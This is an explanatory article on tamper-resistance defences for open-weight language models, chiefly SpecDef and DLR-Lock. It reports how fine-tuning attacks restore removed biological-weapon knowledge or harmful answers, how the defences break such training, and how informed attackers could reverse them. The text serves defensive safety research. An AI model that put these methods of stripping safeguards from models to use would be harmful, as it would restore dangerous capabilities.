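Rosati and colleagues then connect curvature to the singular values of the weight matrices. In a three-layer network, the more the middle matrix stretches the signal passing from the first layer to the third, the more a change in the third layer affects the first layer's gradient. They prove that the largest curvature is at least the spectral norm of a chosen matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the surrounding layers and on how well the directions line up. This lower bound can be close to zero if the directions do not line up, so it helps to enlarge several singular values in several layers.

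When researchers raised a singular value from 1 to 50 in small networks, both the curvature and the number of training steps increased. However, they set the learning rate to 0.1 divided by the measured curvature, so some of the slowdown came from their choice of learning rate.

SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a matrix by a number α, then inserts a compensating layer that divides the same directions by α. For example, if α = 1,000 and only the largest singular value is changed, diag(2, 0.5) becomes diag(2000, 0.5), followed by diag(0.001, 1). Their product is still diag(2, 0.5). In most of the language-model experiments, Rosati and colleagues changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even when α was a billion, the model's scores on standard tests changed by at most 1 point.

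### The contrast with spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation usually shrinks a matrix's largest singular value, and SpecDef enlarges it, so a network cannot have both properties.

Applying SpecDef with α = 1,000 to the first matrix of the two-layer example would raise the layerwise bound from 4 to 4,000. The network would still compute the same function, so its true Lipschitz constant would remain 1. For the input (0.9, 0.2), the certified radius would fall from 0.124 to 0.000124, while the decision boundary would remain 0.495 away. Fooling the network by altering the input would be exactly as hard as before.

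With α = 10,000 in five layers, SpecDef could multiply a finite layerwise bound by 10²⁰. A network can therefore have a high layerwise bound and still be insensitive to its input and very hard to fine-tune by ordinary methods.

Spectral normalisation may even make retraining easier. Rosati and colleagues expect that simply flattening the loss would fail as a defence, because lower curvature allows larger learning rates, though they add that reducing curvature more selectively might give some resistance. They also prove that if the data are bounded and the network's other components do not amplify signals much, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. SpecDef relies on raising curvature through these matrices, so a developer who keeps every spectral norm at 1 cannot use it. Rosati and colleagues did not measure how quickly a spectrally normalised network can be retrained,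 so easier retraining remains a prediction.

### The relearning experiments

The main test used language models from which developers had tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, and measured accuracy on 255 other questions. They stopped a run when accuracy passed 60%, after 510 steps, or when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled, at which point they counted the model as broken.

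SpecDef was compared with ten earlier defences. One of them, Deep Ignorance, filters dangerous material out of the training data, while most of the others modify a model that has already learned it. SpecDef was applied to a model already treated with one of these methods, ELM. For this experiment, the results table lists the model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the appendix lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

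The table gives the number of steps, then the final accuracy in per cent, at three of the five learning rates. Each result is an average of three runs.

| Defence | Accuracy before | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 / 60.7 | 20 / 62.9 | 10 / 60.9 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 / 60.7 | 23 / 62.1 | 20 / 67.1 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 510 / 46.8 | 30 / 62.7 | 33 / 65.0 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 510 / 55.8 | 30 / 63.4 | 23 / 65.1 |
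| RR | 25.1 | 300 / 59.5 | 23 / 61.0 | 23 / 64.3 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 510 / 30.7 | 66 / 63.8 | 66 / 61.8 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | 510 / 44.4 | 70 / 61.6 | 50 / 62.4 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5 | 510 / 45.6 | 43 / 62.6 | 63 / 65.1 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 510 / 50.6 | 40 / 61.6 | 46 / 63.1 |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | 510 / 49.9 | 40 / 62.9 | 30 / 61.8 |
| Deep Ignorance | 40.8 | – | 510 / 47.6 | 126 / 61.8 |
| SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20.4 | 10 / 19.5 (broken) | 10 / 19.1 (broken) | 10 / 19.5 (broken) |

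At the lowest learning rate, seven of the ten earlier defences kept accuracy below 60% for all 510 steps. At the highest, all ten failed, and the slowest to fail lasted an average of 126 steps. Someone who tested only the lowest rate would have thought that most of them worked.

With SpecDef, every run at all five learning rates broke the model within 10 steps. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence because an attacker wants a useful model. SpecDef therefore succeeded by making training diverge rather than slowing it down. The lowest learning rate in the test was 10⁻⁶, because no lower rate had reached the target within 510 steps.

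The result also depends on a large multiplier. With α = 1,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, average accuracy reached 42.4%, and not every run broke the model. Smaller multipliers can speed up training, because they make the gradients larger without making training diverge. With the Muon optimiser at one learning rate, the average number of steps to pass 60% fell from 316 without SpecDef to 140 with α = 1,000, although the number varied greatly between runs. With α = 100,000, every Muon run broke the model.

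SpecDef also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, against LoRA fine-tuning meant to make it give harmful answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the undefended model passed the 60% threshold for harmful answers after 580 steps. With α = 10,000, every run broke the model within 10 steps. In tests on an image generator whose developers had removed Van Gogh's style, the model with the strongest settings produced only black images after retraining.

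### Attackers who know the defence

Rosati and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable attacker can restore fast training with overhead that grows linearly with model size. The result applies to SpecDef and a broad class of other methods that work by slowing training.

They therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where someone is. SpecDef could stop a user from accidentally removing a model's safeguards through routine fine-tuning. It might also deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but they do not expect it to stop a state weapons programme. SpecDef also restricts legitimate users, since it blocks fine-tuning on harmless as well as harmful data.

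Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about this kind of defence. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, they argue that the known ways of changing a network's weights without changing its function follow simple patterns, which an informed attacker can detect and reverse with negligible effort.

A developer might instead use training to find weights that are harder to retrain. Sakamoto and colleagues think this is self-defeating, because the developer has to use gradient descent to find weights from which gradient descent works badly. They tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. One penalty favoured distance from the original weights and the other favoured curvature. No run greatly increased either one while preserving the network's function, although simply rescaling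 the weights does. These penalties are rough substitutes for difficulty of retraining, so the experiment does not rule out that a better one would work.

They also criticise the 2025 version of SpecDef because it enlarges singular values through training, which does not guarantee that the model keeps its general abilities. This objection does not apply to the 2026 version, whose compensating layer preserves the model's function up to rounding errors.

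Their own method, DLR-Lock, replaces the feed-forward network in each transformer block with a chain of many thin layers trained to compute nearly the same function. It does not depend on singular values. During prediction, the program can discard each layer's intermediate results as it goes, but training has to keep or recompute them to calculate gradients. A longer chain therefore greatly increases the memory or computation needed for training.

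Sakamoto and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, using chains of 140 to 150 layers. They then fine-tuned the locked and original models on text from Wikipedia. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many words and word fragments to reach its best loss as the original needed to reach that same loss. Fine-tuning the locked model took at least 6.4 times as much computation when its extra calculations were included. At the highest learning rate, the locked model diverged while the original trained normally.

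The lock also made the original model slightly worse. Its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 36.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 55.9% to 50.7% on a set of easy science questions. The lock slows predictions too, though by only 22% for a larger model with 8 billion parameters running on long inputs.

Sakamoto and colleagues tested several attacks that use full knowledge of DLR-Lock, and none brought the compute needed for fine-tuning back down. Removing the lock took about as much compute as creating it. But an attacker who removes it once can share the unlocked model with others. No lock can stop someone who has the resources to train an equivalent model from scratch.

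These results are hard to compare with those for SpecDef because Rosati and colleagues counted the steps needed to recover removed knowledge, while Sakamoto and colleagues measured how hard it was to learn to predict ordinary text. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a problem throughout the field, since studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight language models, some with added defences.
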